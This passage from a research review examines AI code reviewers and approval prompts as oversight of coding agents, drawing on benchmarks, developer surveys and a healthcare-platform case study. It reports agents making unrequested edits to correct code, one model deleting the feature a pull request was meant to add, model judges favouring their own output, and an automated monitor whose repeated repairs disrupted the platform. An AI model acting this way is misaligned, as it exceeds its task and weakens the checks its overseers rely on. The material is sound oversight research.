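Across both groups, the best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which is about five months newer. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The bugs in the right-hand column matter most for oversight because they had already got past whatever human review the projects had, so an AI reviewer that finds nearly two thirds of them adds a lot.

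Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% isn't a measure of human skill. It follows from the decision to take half the bugs from each group. The combined figure is simply

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.642) = 0.821,

which assumes that people would find the same bugs as before if they also had the AI's review in front of them. They might not. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

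The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these changes were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and finding the rest required knowledge of other code or of how the program runs. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Some of the remaining drop may be because the models' training data included the public projects and perhaps the later bug fixes.

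An older set of agents did much less well. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes with known defects, and the best found about a third of the defects. GPT-5-mini took part in both tests and scored about the same in each. It found 33.7% of the known defects in *CR-Bench-v2*, when it could revise its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs that had got past human review in the other test. Newer models therefore seem to account for much of the gap between the headline figures.

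Pereira and colleagues also counted how many of each system's comments were useful, whether or not they concerned the known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well on that measure, at 78.0%, but found only 8.1% of the defects. A developer who used it every day would see mostly useful comments and couldn't tell from them what it had missed. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use such agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

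#### False alarms

Neither test gives a false-alarm rate. In Yang's test, Opus 5 made about six findings per change, but only one bug per change was known in advance. The other findings may have been real bugs that nobody had recorded, or false alarms.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises earlier research on models trained to criticise code. It reports that these models caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. It adds that a person working with such a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

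*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gives a rough measure of how recent models handle correct code. The researchers asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that needed no changes, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the feature that the pull request was meant to add.

The instruction to "fix" encourages edits, five pull requests are a small sample, and many of the edits may have been harmless. But when the researchers added an external checker, which found no problems, all three models left the code unchanged in every run. A team that lets an AI reviewer apply its own corrections may need a similar check, because each unnecessary edit adds code that nobody has read.

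#### Whether the author and the reviewer share blind spots

A model's review of its own code adds little if it misses flaws for the same reason it wrote them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites evidence that models acting as judges prefer their own output. The preference is mostly justified, because models that produce better answers also judge better, but it does harm when the model's own answer is wrong.

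In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a revised one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests, and how many solutions the review repaired or broke.

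| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, so a model can often find its own mistakes on a second look. Claude did only slightly better, repairing 26 of the same 33. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures. On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code, and a weaker reviewer made good code worse. However, contest problems specify exactly what the program must do, so these results are weak evidence about flaws that come from a missing requirement.

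In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from avoiding shared blind spots, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also found problems with the records of the same-model reviews, excluded one run and could not verify the others.

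A different model therefore probably helps somewhat, but the two reviews are not independent, so multiplying their miss rates would be misleading. Song cites research on more than 350 models which found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

#### What people do with AI reviews

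In Newman's survey, 78% of respondents said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. For speed, the figures were 68% and 11%. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy load may lead people to adopt AI review, so AI review may not be the cause of the difficulty. Opinions about quality are also weak evidence about missed bugs, as Gemini Code Assist shows.

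In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms but not missed flaws, since nobody has a reason to look at lines the AI passed over. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. According to Kerner, only 22% tracked how many defects reached users, so most of these organisations could not easily tell whether their AI reviewers were missing too much.

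A survey by TestMu AI, a company that sells software testing, found that teams that had a second model judge their code were more likely to ship code they didn't understand (29% against 15%). TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* attributes the difference to using the second model, but it could equally be that teams with more generated code are more likely both to use a second model and to ship code they don't understand.

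An AI reviewer can count as oversight for the bugs it finds, if someone fixes them. It may be particularly useful for a flaw like the one in `open_safe`, which a person may miss because they have never heard of it. But code can pass an AI review and still contain a serious bug, even when the reviewer is the best model in Yang's test.

### Approval prompts

Tests and diffs won't show that an agent read a file of passwords and sent its contents to an outside service before writing a flawless function. Approval prompts give a person a chance to refuse those actions before the agent takes them.

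In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. Approving without close review isn't always careless, because many requests are familiar and harmless. The survey also didn't ask which actions respondents had approved in advance through their settings.

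Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among respondents who said they carefully checked most or all of an agent's code, 61% often allowed at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one in either direction. Inspecting diffs was a better predictor of care, as developers who did so were less likely to allow four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

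People who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It is unclear which came first, since some people may have learned about the dangers because an action they approved went wrong.

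Approving an action is in some ways harder than reviewing code. The person approving has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work, whereas a code reviewer can see what has already changed in a diff and return to it later. Wu and colleagues cite research on other kinds of software showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

Experienced users may supervise agents by watching for signs of trouble instead of answering every request. Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, which Wu and colleagues cite, show that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This approach can be sensible, since someone who reads three requests properly may do more good than someone who clicks through 50. But the data don't show whether these users interrupted the agent at the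 right moments.

People who interrupt an agent seem to watch mostly for wasted work. In Wu's survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption also comes too late if a command deletes data within a second.

An approval prompt counts as oversight only when the person reads the request and can tell what it will do. If nobody reads it, the log still shows that a person gave permission. When a second model approves actions instead, as now happens by default in some Claude Code sessions, it may miss flaws in them or share the first model's blind spots, just as it may when reviewing code.

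Many developers would prefer limits that work when nobody is paying attention. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and 59% of the answers mentioned restricting what agents can do, showing what agents are doing or making mistakes reversible. One respondent said they would be more comfortable "if it were difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure".

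### Where control lay when agents did the writing and the reviewing

Silent failures were the main problem on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied. They interviewed its operator twice and compared her account with six months of project records. A coding agent wrote the platform, and a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation reviewed each change. Both ran on Claude models, so they may have missed the same errors. For difficult decisions, the operator could also ask models from several companies the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' responses.

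The operator delegated most of the technical judgement but kept the decisions with lasting effects. She decided what went live and which lessons went into a rulebook that the agent reread at the start of every session. Choosing the lessons gave her some control over future code she would never read.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with 84 items from public security guidance and US health-privacy rules, which nobody had consulted when building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the items. But a check can cover a concern without catching the fault, and several checks failed without anyone noticing at first.

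One audit simply stopped running and reported no failure. Several backup monitors did run but looked at the wrong thing. They confirmed that intermediate events had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed. Another report calculated its pass rate as

checks passed ÷ checks that returned a result.

If ten of 100 checks fail to run and the other 90 pass, dividing the passes by the number of checks that ran gives a pass rate of 100%. Dividing by the number that should have run would give 90% and reveal the problem.

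In the most damaging fault, a monitor wrongly flagged a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it automatically, which disrupted the platform's operations. A person who received the same alert might have looked at the job and left it alone. Automatic action is safer when it can cause nothing worse than a delay, as when a failing test blocks a merge.

This is one case, and the operator's account may be too favourable because she helped create both the platform and the way she supervised it. The records show that she exercised real control without reading the code, mostly over things she could see for herself, but not whether her approach led to fewer defects than another would have. For example, she could check whether the scheduling page worked by opening it on a private copy of the system. For the backups she relied on monitors, although restoring a backup would have been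 the direct test.
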